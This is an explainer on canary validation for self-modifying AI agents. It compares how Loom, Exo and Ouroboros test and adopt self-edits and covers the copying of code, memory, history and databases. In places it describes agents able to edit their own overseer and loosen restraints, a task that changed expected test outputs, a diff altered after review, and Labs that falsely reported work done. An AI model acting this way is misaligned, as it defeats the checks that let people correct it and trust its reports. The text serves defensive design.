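# Canary validation for self-modifying software: testing a changed build on a copy before adopting it

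## What is canary validation, and which software edits itself?

Canary validation is a method for updating software that edits its own code. The system applies a proposed change to a copy of itself, tests the copy, and replaces the running version only if the copy passes. The idea comes from release engineering, where companies try a new version on a small part of their traffic before releasing it to everyone.

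Canary validation now matters for AI agents. An agent here is a program that calls a language model in a loop. The model picks an action, such as opening a file or running a command, and the program carries it out and returns the result so the model can pick the next one. Much of what an agent can do depends on the ordinary code and text around the model, and an agent that can edit code can edit these too. *Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edited itself sixteen times during one long video-game task while it kept playing.

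### The terms, on one small change

*First Light*, by the developer lispmeister (2026), describes Loom, a 2,214-line agent that works on its own source code. Loom's read_file tool returned the text of a file, and a change to the tool added a number in front of each line.

A *build* is one version of the system's code, prompts, configuration and dependencies, ready to run. The *live instance* is the running copy that does real work and holds the current state; in Loom it is an agent named Prime. A supervising program clones the source repository into a virtual machine and starts a second agent there, the Lab, which reads a written task and edits the clone rather than Prime's running copy. The Lab is a simple kind of *fork*, a copy of a running system or session at one moment that then develops separately. Forks differ in how much they copy. The Lab gets Prime's source code but none of its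 conversation. The agent in Eidhof's *Self-Forking Agents* also copies only its code, into a second working directory of the same repository. In *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents, a fork also inherits the original agent's transcript up to the chosen point.

The Lab changed 12 lines in two files. A changed build awaiting a decision is called the *candidate*. Prime fetched the candidate and ran the test suite, and all 90 tests passed. The *gate* is the mechanism that determines whether to adopt a candidate, and Loom's gate accepts one if its tests pass. *Promotion* makes the candidate the live version. *Rollback* returns to an earlier build or an earlier saved state; for Loom's code, this takes one command in git, the version-control system. The whole cycle took under 40 seconds, though lispmeister admits orchestrating this run by hand. In its later successful runs, Loom did tasks no harder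 than adding a comment or counting source files.

A *canary* is a running copy of the candidate that a person or program observes to decide whether to adopt it. Loom never quite had one, because its tests exercised the changed code but nobody started an agent with the new tool and watched it work. Suppose the language model mistakes the line numbers for part of the file and writes them back when it makes an edit. Every test of read_file would still pass, but the agent would damage the files it edited. A canary given a single editing job would probably have exposed the fault. lispmeister concedes that a subtle *regression* (something the old build did correctly and the new one does worse) could get past all 90 tests.

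Krentsel and colleagues write the gate down as a function, which they call the guardian. Let π be the agent code now in force, π′ the candidate and s the state of the whole system. The guardian G returns 1 or 0, and

next version = π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, otherwise π.

The formula does not specify how G decides. Exo's default guardian checks only that the candidate builds, meaning its code can be turned into a runnable program. Krentsel and colleagues mention trials in forked environments as a richer check but leave them to future work. In canary validation, G decides by starting π′ on a fork, giving it work and examining what happens. A gate protects only if the candidate cannot change it. The Loom task weakened this safeguard because its instructions had the Lab update the expected outputs in the test file along with the tool.

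### Where the word comes from

Miners took caged canaries underground because the birds are smaller than people and breathe faster, so they succumb to dangerous gases sooner. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running large services, defines the software practice as deploying a change to part of a service for a limited time and evaluating how the change performs. That part is the canary, and the rest is the control.

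In Google's example, a faulty release fails 20% of the requests it handles. Deploying it everywhere at once would give users a 20% error rate, but sending it only 5% of traffic keeps the overall rate to 1% (0.20 × 0.05). Engineers can still see the fault plainly as long as they measure the canary and the control separately. Google justifies exposing any users at all on the grounds that test environments never match production exactly and tests never cover every situation, so some defects appear only under real use.

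Live use is therefore part of the definition. Google says that load tests with artificial traffic are useful for finding defects, but explicitly does not count them as canarying. By that standard, most of what self-modifying agents do, or could do, under this name would not qualify. An agent often has one live instance and perhaps one user, so there is no 5% of instances or users to test on. Its canary runs on a fork, with recorded or invented tasks and often no live users. A bad candidate then hurts nobody during the trial, which is better than a 1% error rate, but the trial is less realistic. Google warns that artificial load exercises much of a system's code but few of the states that the system gets into over time. A shadow run, in which the candidate receives copies of live inputs and its outputs are discarded, falls between the two senses of canarying.

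Sources also differ on how close a canary is to an A/B test, in which a company shows two versions to two groups of users. Google describes canarying as effectively an A/B test, since it compares two populations. *Canary Release*, an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes them by purpose and speed. An A/B test can need days to reach statistical significance, while a canary rollout should finish in minutes or hours. The forked canary makes a comparison, as in Google's description, but its purpose is the one in *Canary Release*, to catch harm before adoption.

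Canary validation overlaps with some related practices. A unit test checks one piece of code in isolation, for instance that read_file numbers lines correctly, whereas a canary runs the whole changed system. A staging environment is a permanent test installation that releases pass through before reaching users, whereas a fork copies the live system at one moment and is usually deleted afterwards. Blue-green deployment keeps two full installations, one serving and one on standby, and switches traffic between them. It provides a way to switch to the new version and back if necessary, but doesn't specify how to decide whether that version is good enough.

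### What self-modifying software can change

The code around a language model is the *harness*. It assembles the model's input, provides its tools and carries out its actions. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, observe that the term has no settled definition and propose eight components:

- planning
- context and memory
- the interfaces to tools
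- standing instructions
- sandboxing, which sets technical limits on what the agent's code can reach
- permissions, which determine what the agent may do without asking
- checks and logs
- the runtime that handles retries and timeouts

They exclude the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, and the environment that the agent works on, such as a codebase it is repairing. The second exclusion is hard to apply to a self-modifying agent, because the codebase it is repairing is the harness.

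The harness can greatly affect what a given model achieves. Gertler and colleagues cite a mobile-app development benchmark on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The benchmark has 50 tasks, so the model solved only a few in either harness, and the comparison did not control for computing effort. Still, the result suggests why an agent might gain from working on its harness.

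The lightest edits change the prompt or notes that the agent will read later. Edits to tools go further. Monperrus describes a "seed agent" that begins with only one tool, create_tool, and writes the others into its live session as it needs them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let coding agents modify themselves over many generations. One improvement, similar to Loom's, allowed a file tool that had always shown entire files to show selected lines. Their system also changed the workflow, the order in which an agent does things, so that the agent made several attempts at a task and a second model chose the best.

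Other systems let the agent edit their core code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes an agent that can edit its full Python codebase, including the overseer, a separate model process that checks about every 30 seconds whether the agent is stuck or has strayed from its task. In Exo, the agent can even rewrite the procedure it uses to decide when to rewrite itself. Permissions and checks are harness components, just as tools and prompts are, so an agent that can edit any part of its harness can also loosen its own restraints.

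Self-modifying systems differ in the timing of their edits as well as the depth. Robeyns and colleagues have one version write its successor, which then goes through a set of benchmarks. Exo replaces the agent's code in the middle of a task and continues with the same history and files, so a bad edit can lose work in progress.

In all these systems the model's weights stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues say their framework could in principle extend to retraining the model, but they left this out because of the computing it would require and the added complexity. Fixed weights make canary validation much more practical. A candidate differs from the old build by some lines of text, which a person can read and a program can copy in seconds. Both versions can also call the same model.

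The gains from such editing can be large. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as working out what roommates owe each other, Krentsel and colleagues found that their self-editing agent cut the model cost of new tasks by 61% compared with the same agent without the ability to edit itself, and both passed 96.9% of the tasks. But editing does not always save money. On game quests that had little in common, Exo cost more per point than two harnesses that did not rewrite themselves. Some edits also seem to make an agent worse. The agent of Robeyns and colleagues started at 17% on a sample of 50 software-repair problems, and later scored 44% at iteration 12, 27% at iteration 13 and 53% at iteration 14. Some of that swing is surely chance, given only 50 problems, but a system that adopted every edit would have gone live with the 27% version.

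### Why such systems test instead of proving

There is an older and stricter answer to the question of when a program should rewrite itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a theoretical machine that adopts a change only after it has proved the change useful. Its initial software has two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The machine also holds a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting program, what it knows of its environment, and a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from now until the end of its life:

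u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here s is the machine's state, Env is the state of the environment, r(t) is the reward at time t, and T is the machine's last moment. The proof searcher works through pairs, each containing a program that rewrites the software and a proof. It stops when it finds a proof that running the paired program now yields higher utility than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs that program, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

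The value of leaving the software alone includes any better rewrites the unchanged machine might find later, so the machine does not simply adopt the first small gain it finds. A proof that switching is better than staying therefore also proves that further searching is not worth the wait. Schmidhuber concludes that each adopted change is globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

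Because of this guarantee, the machine must skip every improvement it cannot prove beneficial. Some improvements are unprovable even in principle, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber adds that a realistic machine with limited time and memory cannot use improvements whose proofs exceed those limits. In software built around a language model, even small changes are hard to prove beneficial. To prove that line numbers in read_file help, somebody would have to write axioms for how numbered text affects a particular model's output, and nobody knows how to do that.

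Zhang and colleagues say that proving most changes are beneficial on balance is "impossible in practice". They give an example much like Loom's, in which a testing tool that suits one setup may confuse a coding agent in another, even though more tools would seem to help. Their Darwin Gödel Machine still rewrites its own code, but it relies on coding benchmark scores instead of proof. Its best agent rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software-repair tasks.

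Replacing proof with testing gives up a good deal of coverage, because a test checks only the cases that somebody ran, while a proof covers every case that the axioms allow. Zhang and colleagues must also assume that an agent with a better benchmark score is a better agent, including at editing its own code. Schmidhuber's machine does not need this assumption, but its guarantee is also conditional. If the axioms misdescribe the machine's environment, the proof no longer guarantees the result there.

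Some narrower properties can still be proved. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that agents cannot gain more authority than their line started with by replacing, forking and rolling back their software, provided that every action passes through the enforcement mechanism and the records are sound. Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that no sequence of self-edits can erase the agent's history, as long as each permitted operation preserves it and the agent cannot access the storage directly. They also show that if the guardian's approval guarantees some property, every version it installs has that property when installed. The default guardian guarantees only that the code builds, so it would approve a read_file that builds but leads the agent to corrupt every file it edits.

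## How does a change get from proposal to adoption?

Canary validation is a cycle of eight steps. A supervisor program, which runs outside both the live instance and the copy, carries out most of them.

1. The supervisor records which build is live and saves the live instance's state, so that there is a known point to return to.
2. It copies the live build, and an agent edits the copy. The edited copy is the candidate.
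3. It builds the candidate.
4. It starts that program in a sandbox under a time limit. The running program is the canary.
5. A test program gives the canary some work and records what happens.
6. The gate, which runs outside the copy, reads those records and accepts or rejects the candidate.
7. The supervisor promotes an accepted candidate or deletes a rejected one.
8. It logs the change, the test results and the decision, for rejected candidates too.

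If the candidate fails to build, start or do its work, the gate rejects it and the live instance keeps running the old build. The time limit catches a canary that hangs, which a check for wrong answers would miss.

Building the changed copy, starting it and giving it work expose different faults. A missing bracket stops the build. A wrong file path in the configuration can survive the build but stop the program as it starts. The fault imagined earlier for Loom, in which the agent copies line numbers back into the files it edits, appears only when the agent does an editing job. A system that skips the later stages saves time but misses the faults that only those stages would expose.

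The gate is outside the canary copy because the copy runs the code being tested. A fault in the code that reports results may cause the copy to report success for work it never did.

The build that goes live must be the build that passed. If the live source code changes while the canary is running, merging the candidate into it produces a combination that nobody has tested. One remedy is to record which version the candidate started from and refuse the merge if that version is no longer live.

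Loom, Exo and Ouroboros each implement part of this cycle, and they leave out different steps.

### Loom

*The Prime and the Lab* (lispmeister, 2026) sets out the first plan for Loom, which followed the cycle closely. Prime, the live agent, sends proposed changes to the Supervisor and never edits its own running copy. Each proposal contains the changed files, a reason and the number of the version Prime started from. The Supervisor is an ordinary program on the host machine that never calls a language model. It applies the change to a copy of Prime's source and boots the result in the Lab, a virtual machine that exists for one experiment.

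In this plan, the Lab runs the changed agent with a small server, about 50 lines of code, that executes any expression Prime sends it. For instance, Prime could have the changed agent handle a request to list a directory, then inspect the result. After a few such probes, Prime sends the Supervisor a verdict, promote or revert, with the probe results as evidence.

To pass, the Lab only had to boot and answer the probes without an error, and lispmeister recognised that a candidate slightly worse at choosing tools would pass every time. Still, the changed agent would have run before anyone adopted it.

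The plan changed a day later. *The program.md Protocol* (lispmeister, 2026) argued that one prompt is enough for a small edit but not for sustained work such as redesigning how the agent manages its context. The Lab therefore became a full agent that writes the change itself. The user and Prime agree on its task file, program.md, which states what to build and how to tell whether it works. When the Lab reports that it is done, Prime repeats the tests and adds its own probes.

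With this revision, the Lab boots from the unchanged source and then edits it, so the process that would answer Prime's probes starts before the edit exists. As a side effect, the probes reach the old version unless something reloads the code.

In the version lispmeister built, nothing sends any probes. Lispmeister's review of the finished code found 146 lines of probe client and server that compile but that no other code calls. The verdict with evidence attached is also gone. To promote a candidate, Prime sends the Supervisor only a generation number. A generation is one pass through the cycle.

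The change to read_file went through this reduced cycle. The task file specified right-aligned line numbers followed by a tab. It also included an instruction not to run the tests, because compiling them inside the virtual machine took about 25 seconds and used up much of the time limit. The Lab edited 12 lines and committed them without running the code, so the new code ran only once before adoption, when Prime ran the 90 tests.

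#### Failures of the rig

Loom went through 17 generations in this form, and most of the early failures came from the test rig, the machinery that starts and watches the copy. Generations 2 to 5 failed because of missing API keys, broken networking between virtual machines and build files that never reached the Lab. In generations 6 to 9 the Labs booted and then ran out of time. lispmeister fixed five bugs before the tenth:

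- The Supervisor did not pass the API key to the Labs, so they tried to call the language model and hung.
- Finished work stayed in the Lab's clone, where Prime could not fetch it.
- Several Labs tried to use the same network port.
- The clock started when the Supervisor requested a Lab, so booting used up working time.
- The Supervisor asked only once whether a Lab was ready, and counted a slow boot as a failure.

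The last five generations all succeeded, in 36 seconds on average.

None of these failures is evidence about the changes the Labs were making. The Supervisor can't distinguish a Lab without an API key from a candidate that hangs, and Loom's log would record "timeout" for both. Running the unchanged build through the rig first would separate the two cases, because if the old build fails there, the fault is in the rig.

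A working test setup can still check too little. lispmeister judged Loom's verification "too shallow" because Prime promoted anything that passed the test suite. At first, Prime did not see which lines had changed. The tasks in later generations were also trivial, so the tests had little to catch.

#### The first autonomous change

The next day, a change went from start to merge without human guidance. *It Rewrote Itself* (lispmeister, 2026) reports that this change, generation 72, came after sixteen autonomous generations had failed. It took 56 seconds and passed 236 tests. It also passed a new second check, in which a language model reads the diff (the list of changed lines) and judges whether it does what the task file asked.

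The first autonomous edit was deliberately safe. It made two private functions public so that tests could call them, and added a 63-line file of tests. The agent's behaviour stayed the same, so the edit was almost certain to pass the old tests. But it was already close to the gate, because one of the two functions reads pass and fail counts from test output and belongs to the file that handles self-modification.

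Generation 58 shortened a tool description to save tokens and passed every test, but the second check, a review by a model, rejected it over a cluttered .gitignore file and a path that only made sense inside the Lab. Both were side effects of the rig, so lispmeister rewrote the reviewer's prompt so that it would ignore such side effects.

A reviewer can also catch failures that a test suite misses. Three Labs running the model Minimax M2.5 read file after file, wrote nothing and reported that they were done. Unchanged code passes its own tests, so all three would have been approved if the suite had been the only check, but Loom's verification caught them.

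lispmeister concludes that the model is now the limiting factor, because Claude Haiku had none of its ten attempts promoted and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on its only one. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Five of Haiku's attempts ran into a timing bug, in which the agent looked for the Lab's work before the Supervisor had fetched it, and the rejected generation 58 was Haiku's too. By the time Opus had its turn, lispmeister had fixed six more bugs in the pipeline.

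Loom's isolation also has a gap at the test step. lispmeister says that a bad modification cannot escape the Lab's virtual machine, but Prime runs the test suite on the host. This executes the candidate's code, along with any tests the Lab wrote, outside the virtual machine before anyone has approved the change. Running the suite in a second, disposable virtual machine would close the gap.

Ten days after generation 72, lispmeister (2026) described the first loop of a successor project, Cambrian, which restored the missing step. Its rig starts the new build, checks that it reports itself healthy and meets a set of contracts, and then kills it. The test never runs the loop that produces the next generation, so a build that can no longer produce a successor could still pass.

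### Exo

Loom's Prime is both the live agent and the judge, so an edit to Prime can change how it judges. In Exo, Krentsel and colleagues instead divide the agent into an executor, which the agent may rewrite freely, and a layer of protected mechanisms, which it may not. They borrow the idea from operating systems, where a small kernel controls the hardware and everything else runs on top of it.

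The executor holds the prompts, the tools, the rules for choosing what the model sees and the procedure for deciding when to edit. It starts at about 1,000 lines. The protected layer and the rest of the core runtime come to roughly 20,000 lines, which

- keep a history of messages, tool calls and replacements that the agent can extend but not erase
- store earlier versions of the agent's memory and files
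- hold its credentials
- control its access to the sandbox
- contain the guardian, Exo's gate.

The agent changes itself by editing the executor's source files in its sandbox, with the same tools it uses for any other code. The old executor keeps running during the edits. The agent then calls a tool to request a replacement, and the guardian builds the candidate and decides whether to adopt it.

Krentsel and colleagues describe the whole system at step t as three parts:

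s_t = (d_t, e_t, π_t)

Here d is the lasting data, such as the history and memory, e is the sandbox with its files and processes, and π is the executor. Replacing π leaves the sandbox unchanged and adds a record of the request and its outcome to the history. A faulty new executor therefore inherits real files and a real task.

Exo's default guardian checks only that the candidate builds, so Exo goes from step 3 of the cycle straight to the decision. The agent can run its own tests before it asks for a replacement, but the guardian does not require any. A new executor normally runs for the first time as the live version.

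Exo still performed well. It trained a game character's combat skills to the maximum for $3.71 in model costs, compared with $7.26 for Codex and $7.95 for Pi, two harnesses that do not rewrite themselves, though each figure comes from a single run. On 20 service faults it had not seen before, its median time to diagnosis was 53 seconds, compared with 81 seconds for the same agent without self-editing.

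In the combat run, Exo found and repaired a weakness in one of its tools during live use. It had written train_combat, which carried out several attacks in one call. When the tool repeatedly failed to attack a target, Exo revised it to skip targets that did not respond and to retreat sooner. Repairing a tool during live use is acceptable in a game, where a failed attack wastes a little time, but an agent that manages a company's servers could do lasting damage before it made the repair.

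Krentsel and colleagues give three reasons for not running a benchmark before each adoption. Many agents have no benchmark to run, and in a survey they cite, 75% of the teams interviewed evaluated their agents without one. Tasks are also getting longer, which makes it expensive to test each candidate on complete tasks, and benchmarks go out of date as the environment changes. These are strong objections to testing every edit on a full benchmark, but a canary that does one short job avoids much, though not all, of the expense. An AppWorld task cost the trained agent about 14 cents, so running one for each of the sixteen edits in the combat run would have added about $2.26 to a bill of $3.71. The estimate is rough, because the two experiments used different models and very different tasks, but it suggests that even a minimal canary could use up much of what the editing saves.

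One way to keep the cost down is to test each edit according to what it can break, a problem that Krentsel and colleagues leave open. A new tool does harm only when the agent calls it, but a change to the code that assembles the model's input affects every later decision. Exo also made a change of this kind when it cut the number of earlier-turn summaries shown to the model to four. A sensible start would be to spend the trial money on changes to the input code.

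### Ouroboros

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev et al., 2026) describes an agent that checks a proposed change mainly by reading it. The agent may edit its own prompts, tools and core code, which all sit in one git repository. A launcher and supervisor outside the repository start and stop it. The longest-running public instance, Hope, had made 1,085 commits to itself by 6 August 2026, after 161 days of talking to people.

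An edit becomes part of Ouroboros in five steps:

1. Fixed code runs a preflight, which checks the version number, the boundaries around data and the size of the code.
2. The system computes a fingerprint of the staged diff, the set of changes waiting to go into the next commit. A fingerprint is a short value that changes if the diff changes.
3. A panel of language models reviews the diff and can block it.
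4. The system computes the fingerprint again and aborts the commit if the two values differ.
5. The agent commits the change, and later tasks run on the new code.

The two fingerprints ensure that the committed text is the same text the panel approved. Without them, an agent could submit a harmless diff, wait for approval, and then add an unreviewed line before the commit. Any write to the repository also cancels the reviews collected so far. Loom has no such check between its test and its merge.

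The owner chooses how much the agent may change. In "light" mode the agent cannot edit its own repository, in "advanced" mode it can edit everything except the files that govern it, and in "pro" mode it can also propose changes to those files. The owner also chooses between two context modes, only one of which has another model examine the whole repository for effects that the diff does not show.

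The panel rejected 63.5% of recent attempts on Hope, but its independence from the agent depends on the setup. In the May 2026 version of *Ouroboros Desktop*, if the owner had an account with only one model provider, one of the three reviewers was the main model that does the agent's own reasoning, and the other two were both a lighter model (Razzhigaev and Kaznacheev, 2026, README). Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers can share blind spots with the agent.

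A reviewer can also miss a fault that any run would expose. According to the changelog in Razzhigaev's README for the original *Ouroboros* (2026), version 6.1.0 introduced compact_context, a tool that summarises old parts of a conversation, and passed 131 smoke tests (quick checks that the basic functions work). But every call to the tool ended in an error because its function lacked a parameter, which the next version, 6.2.0, fixed. A canary that called the tool once would have found the fault.

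#### What the health checks run

Razzhigaev and colleagues list "staging health checks" and crash rollback among their safeguards, which suggests that something starts the new version and monitors it. They do not specify what the checks run, and the appendix that describes the safeguards in full does not mention the checks.

The documentation of earlier versions gives some hints. For the desktop edition, Razzhigaev and Kaznacheev describe agent_startup_checks.py as doing "startup verification and health checks", and mention that the launcher performs a health check over the loopback address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. Such a check normally establishes that a program has started and answers requests. The original version had a function named _verify_worker_sha_after_spawn, which, judging by its name, confirms that a newly started worker process is running the expected commit.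 This check once delayed startup by 90 seconds. A later release moved it to the background, so a worker could begin before the check had finished.

None of this involves giving the new version a task. If the current checks resemble the earlier ones, they would catch a build that cannot start but miss the broken compact_context, because a tool that fails when called does not stop the agent from starting.

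Crash rollback handles builds that do not start or do not stay running. The original version kept a second git branch, ouroboros-stable, as a fallback in case the newest code crashed. A version that runs badly without crashing does not trigger this kind of rollback. For example, Hope sometimes sent people the same message twice, and it was the recipients who noticed.

### Which of them run the changed build first?

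| Design | What it copies | What it checks before adoption | Who decides | Does the changed agent start first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loom, first plan | Source code, into a virtual machine | Answers to probes | Prime, the live agent | Yes |
| Loom, as built | Source code, into a virtual machine | Test suite, later also a model's review of the diff | Prime | No, only the tests run |
| Exo, default | Source code, as files in the agent's sandbox | Whether the candidate builds | The guardian, outside the executor | No |
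| Ouroboros | No separate copy described; edits wait in the agent's own repository | Preflight and review of the diff | Preflight code and a panel of models | Unclear, since the staging checks are unspecified |

Of the working systems, only Loom is known to run any of the changed code before adopting it, and it runs the parts that its tests reach. None of these systems is known to test the changed agent on a task before adoption. Cambrian does start the changed agent before adopting it.

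The designs that make the adoption decision most independently of the software being changed also test the candidate's behaviour least. Exo's guardian is outside the executor's control, but it runs only one check on the candidate. Loom's Prime could run many, but Prime is the agent being modified, so a promoted edit may change how it runs them. A design could combine independence with more behavioural testing. Exo's guardian could start the candidate on a fork, and Cambrian's rig already runs its checks from outside the new build.

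The missing step would be easy to add to Loom. A Lab is already an agent that boots in its own virtual machine and completes a small job, in 36 seconds on average. Prime could boot a second Lab from the candidate, ask it to edit one file, and compare the result with the request. This would roughly double the length of the cycle. Currently, the next Lab tests the change by accident, because it starts from a clone of the newly adopted source. If the line numbers in read_file do lead the model to damage files, the first evidence will be a botched edit in the next generation, when Prime is already running the same code.

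## What has to be copied for the test to mean anything?

A second Lab booted from Loom's candidate would start with an empty conversation, while Prime's would already contain files that the old read_file returned without line numbers. If the mix of unnumbered and numbered files confuses the model, the Lab will pass but Prime will fail after the update.

Any layer of state that the supervisor does not copy is either missing from the canary or shared with the live instance. The test can fail to reveal faults that depend on a missing layer, and it can damage the live system through a shared one. The layers range from source code to the services the agent contacts, and no single mechanism copies them all.

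### Source code, dependencies and configuration

A git worktree is an easy way to copy source code. It is a second working directory attached to the same repository, like the one Eidhof's agent uses. Git fills it with the files of one commit, and edits in one directory don't affect the other. But the new worktree lacks uncommitted edits, as well as the installed packages and local settings that projects usually tell git to ignore, so a candidate may fail to start there for reasons unrelated to the change. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that worktrees also suit text better than large binary files, because each one duplicates all the working files.

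Git worktrees share their repository's branches. If the original Ouroboros had tested candidates in a worktree, a canary that deleted the fallback branch, ouroboros-stable, would have deleted it for the live instance too. Loom uses a full clone, which has its own branches. In the current Ouroboros, Razzhigaev and colleagues give sub-agents their own worktrees, but only the parent agent may commit the sub-agents' patches.

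A container image copies the dependencies as well. It is a stack of read-only layers that hold the program, its libraries and the operating system's files. Each container started from the image writes to its own layer on top, and Docker, a widely used container system, can save that layer as part of a new image. If the canary instead installs its libraries from a list, it may get newer versions than the live instance has, and the test then measures the effects of both the new libraries and the changed build.

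Krentsel and colleagues warn that Docker image snapshots omit process memory and any source code mounted from the host machine. This matters in Exo because the agent edits its executor through a directory mounted in its sandbox. If that directory is on the host, a snapshot of the sandbox omits the code under test. A container started from the snapshot then has no executor source, or has the live instance's source if somebody mounts the same directory again.

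The supervisor has to copy the configuration and then edit it. The canary needs the same model and settings as the live instance, but an exact copy also contains the live port numbers, file paths and database address. Port clashes stopped several of Loom's Labs. Keeping the live database address is worse, because the canary starts normally and writes to live data.

### Process memory and matching files

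A running process holds state that may never be written to disk, such as open connections, background threads, queued work and loaded data. A canary started from files alone lacks that state, so it can test whether the program starts, but it misses faults that appear only with a long-open shell or a full cache.

The fastest way to copy memory is fork, a Unix system call that splits one process into two. The operating system copies almost no data at first. Both processes share the same memory pages (typically 4 KiB each), which the system marks read-only. When either process tries to write to a page, the processor signals a fault, and the system makes a private copy of that page and lets the write continue. This technique, called *copy-on-write*, makes a fork nearly instantaneous even for a very large process.

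Fork copies only the thread that called it. If another thread held a lock at that moment, the new process inherits the lock without the thread that would release it, and may wait for it forever. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that agents are prone to this because Python libraries for calling language models keep connections and background threads inside the agent's process. Their sandbox moves these into a separate proxy process so that the agent has only one thread when it forks.

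CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) can copy a group of processes by saving their memory, threads, process IDs and open files to disk and later rebuilding them from that record. Restoring requires elevated privileges. Guo and colleagues note that the restored copy shares no memory with the original.

A virtual-machine snapshot saves the memory of an entire guest computer, including its operating system. Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, leaves the disk out of its snapshots, so the disk has to be copied separately.

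Dong and colleagues give these figures for several mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Saves files? | Saves process memory? | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Yes, tracked files | No | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Docker commit and restart | Yes | No | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Firecracker snapshot | No | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CRIU with a file copy | Yes | Yes | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
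| E2B, a virtual-machine sandbox | Yes | Yes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | Yes | Yes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s |

The single figures are averages from software-repair tasks. DeltaBox is fast partly because it saves only what has changed, and one step of those tasks changed only about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the files.

Dong and colleagues needed this speed for agents that try many alternative actions and return to earlier states after failures. Canary validation needs only one or two copies per candidate, so an extra second hardly matters next to Loom's 36-second cycle. Copying speed matters more for very large sessions. Guo and colleagues cut the time to clone a chip-design session from 86.5 seconds to about one second, using a program that imitates the Linux kernel and can fork a whole container.

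For a canary, it matters whether the copy is complete. DeltaBox saves only the files in the repository the agent is working on, so an agent whose own code is stored elsewhere would share that code with its fork. Published descriptions can also conflict. Guo and colleagues list E2B as saving no process memory, but Dong and colleagues tested a self-hosted version that did save it. It is safest to check the copy directly, as Dong and colleagues did by having each copy read back 64 MiB of inherited memory.

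The files and memory must also come from the same moment. Suppose an agent has just renamed a function, and its process has the new name in memory. If the supervisor pairs that memory with files from a minute earlier, the canary calls a function that does not exist, and the gate rejects a sound candidate. Dong and colleagues avoid this by making the copy when the agent has finished an action and is waiting for the model. To restore the copy, they switch the files before letting the process continue.

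Process memory also contains the old code, which is a problem when testing a code change. A fork of the live agent is a good baseline copy but, like the Lab in Loom's revised plan, it runs the old build until it loads the candidate. Exo's design suggests a solution. The supervisor would fork the sandbox with its running processes and start the new executor on the fork. The canary would then run the new code with the same open shell and half-finished job as the live instance.

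The trial changes the copy too, because test suites leave caches and temporary files behind. Dong and colleagues save the state before a test and restore it afterwards. A supervisor that runs several trials should likewise start each one from the same saved state.

### Conversation history and long-term memory

A conversation is easier to copy than a process if the harness keeps it as an append-only log, which it can extend but not rewrite. Suppose the log contains the events

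h = (e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

A fork at event k starts with

h′ = (e₁, e₂, …, eₖ), where k ≤ n,

and then adds its own events. Since neither session can alter the part they share, the fork can store a reference to event k instead of copying everything before it. Exo's history supports forking from an earlier event.

Some events are bad places to fork. If the fork comes after a tool call but before its result, for example, the copied history ends with a request that has no result. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol (2025), a standard for connecting code editors to agents, would have each agent report the positions it can fork from.

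Some tests cannot fail unless the copy includes the conversation history. Exo's edit that kept only four summaries of earlier turns has no effect in a new conversation, which has no earlier turns. A canary with an empty history would pass no matter how badly the edit affected long tasks.

Copying only the history causes different problems. Anthropic warns in its Claude Agent SDK documentation that forking a session copies the conversation but not the files. If the fork edits a file, every session in the same directory gets the edited version. The SDK's "continue" option also reopens the most recent session in the current directory, so a live agent that restarts this way after a test might reopen the canary's session instead of its own. Giving the canary its own directory avoids both problems.

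Long-term memory is what an agent keeps between conversations, often as notes in files or a database. Hope, the long-running Ouroboros instance, had published 227 MB of memory artifacts by August 2026. Razzhigaev and colleagues often started their benchmark runs of Ouroboros with empty memory or gave each task its own separate memory. This prevents one task from affecting another, but it also removes the old notes that a candidate might handle badly. When they let memory accumulate over a series of tasks, some stored lessons became outdated, and the agent sometimes retrieved a lesson from the wrong domain.

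A canary for Hope would encounter such faults only if it had the accumulated memory. It should have its own copy, because if it wrote to shared memory, the live agent would end up with notes about events that happened only in a test.

### Databases

An agent may also keep its memory or its users' data in a database. Copying a small one whole is simple. For a large one, the supervisor can create a *branch*, a second writable version that shares unchanged data with the original. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, describe several designs:

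- Neon marks a position in the write-ahead log, the database's running record of changes, and shares unchanged pages with the original.
- Xata copies disk blocks when a branch writes to them, underneath an unmodified PostgreSQL database.
- Dolt stores the data in a tree and identifies each part by a hash of its contents, so two versions can share every identical part.

PostgreSQL 18 can also clone a database's files quickly on a copy-on-write filesystem, but it strictly limits other use of the database during cloning. This is awkward if the live instance is working at the time.

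Neon runs queries at almost full speed, but takes 25 times as long as Dolt to create a branch and 1,500 times as long to switch between branches. Dolt's reads become 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulate. Ang and colleagues were studying agents that may create thousands of branches for a single task. A canary needs only one branch and then runs ordinary work on it, so fast reads matter more than fast branching. Slow reads could also make a sound candidate exceed its time limit.

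The branch must include the schema, which defines the tables and columns, because a candidate may add a column. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) describes a browser database for agents' memory that forks rows and schema together by recording a timestamp in its log of row versions. The agent later merges the branch into the main version or drops it. After a canary test, the supervisor should normally drop the branch even if the candidate passes, because the branch contains the results of test tasks and the live data has changed since the fork.

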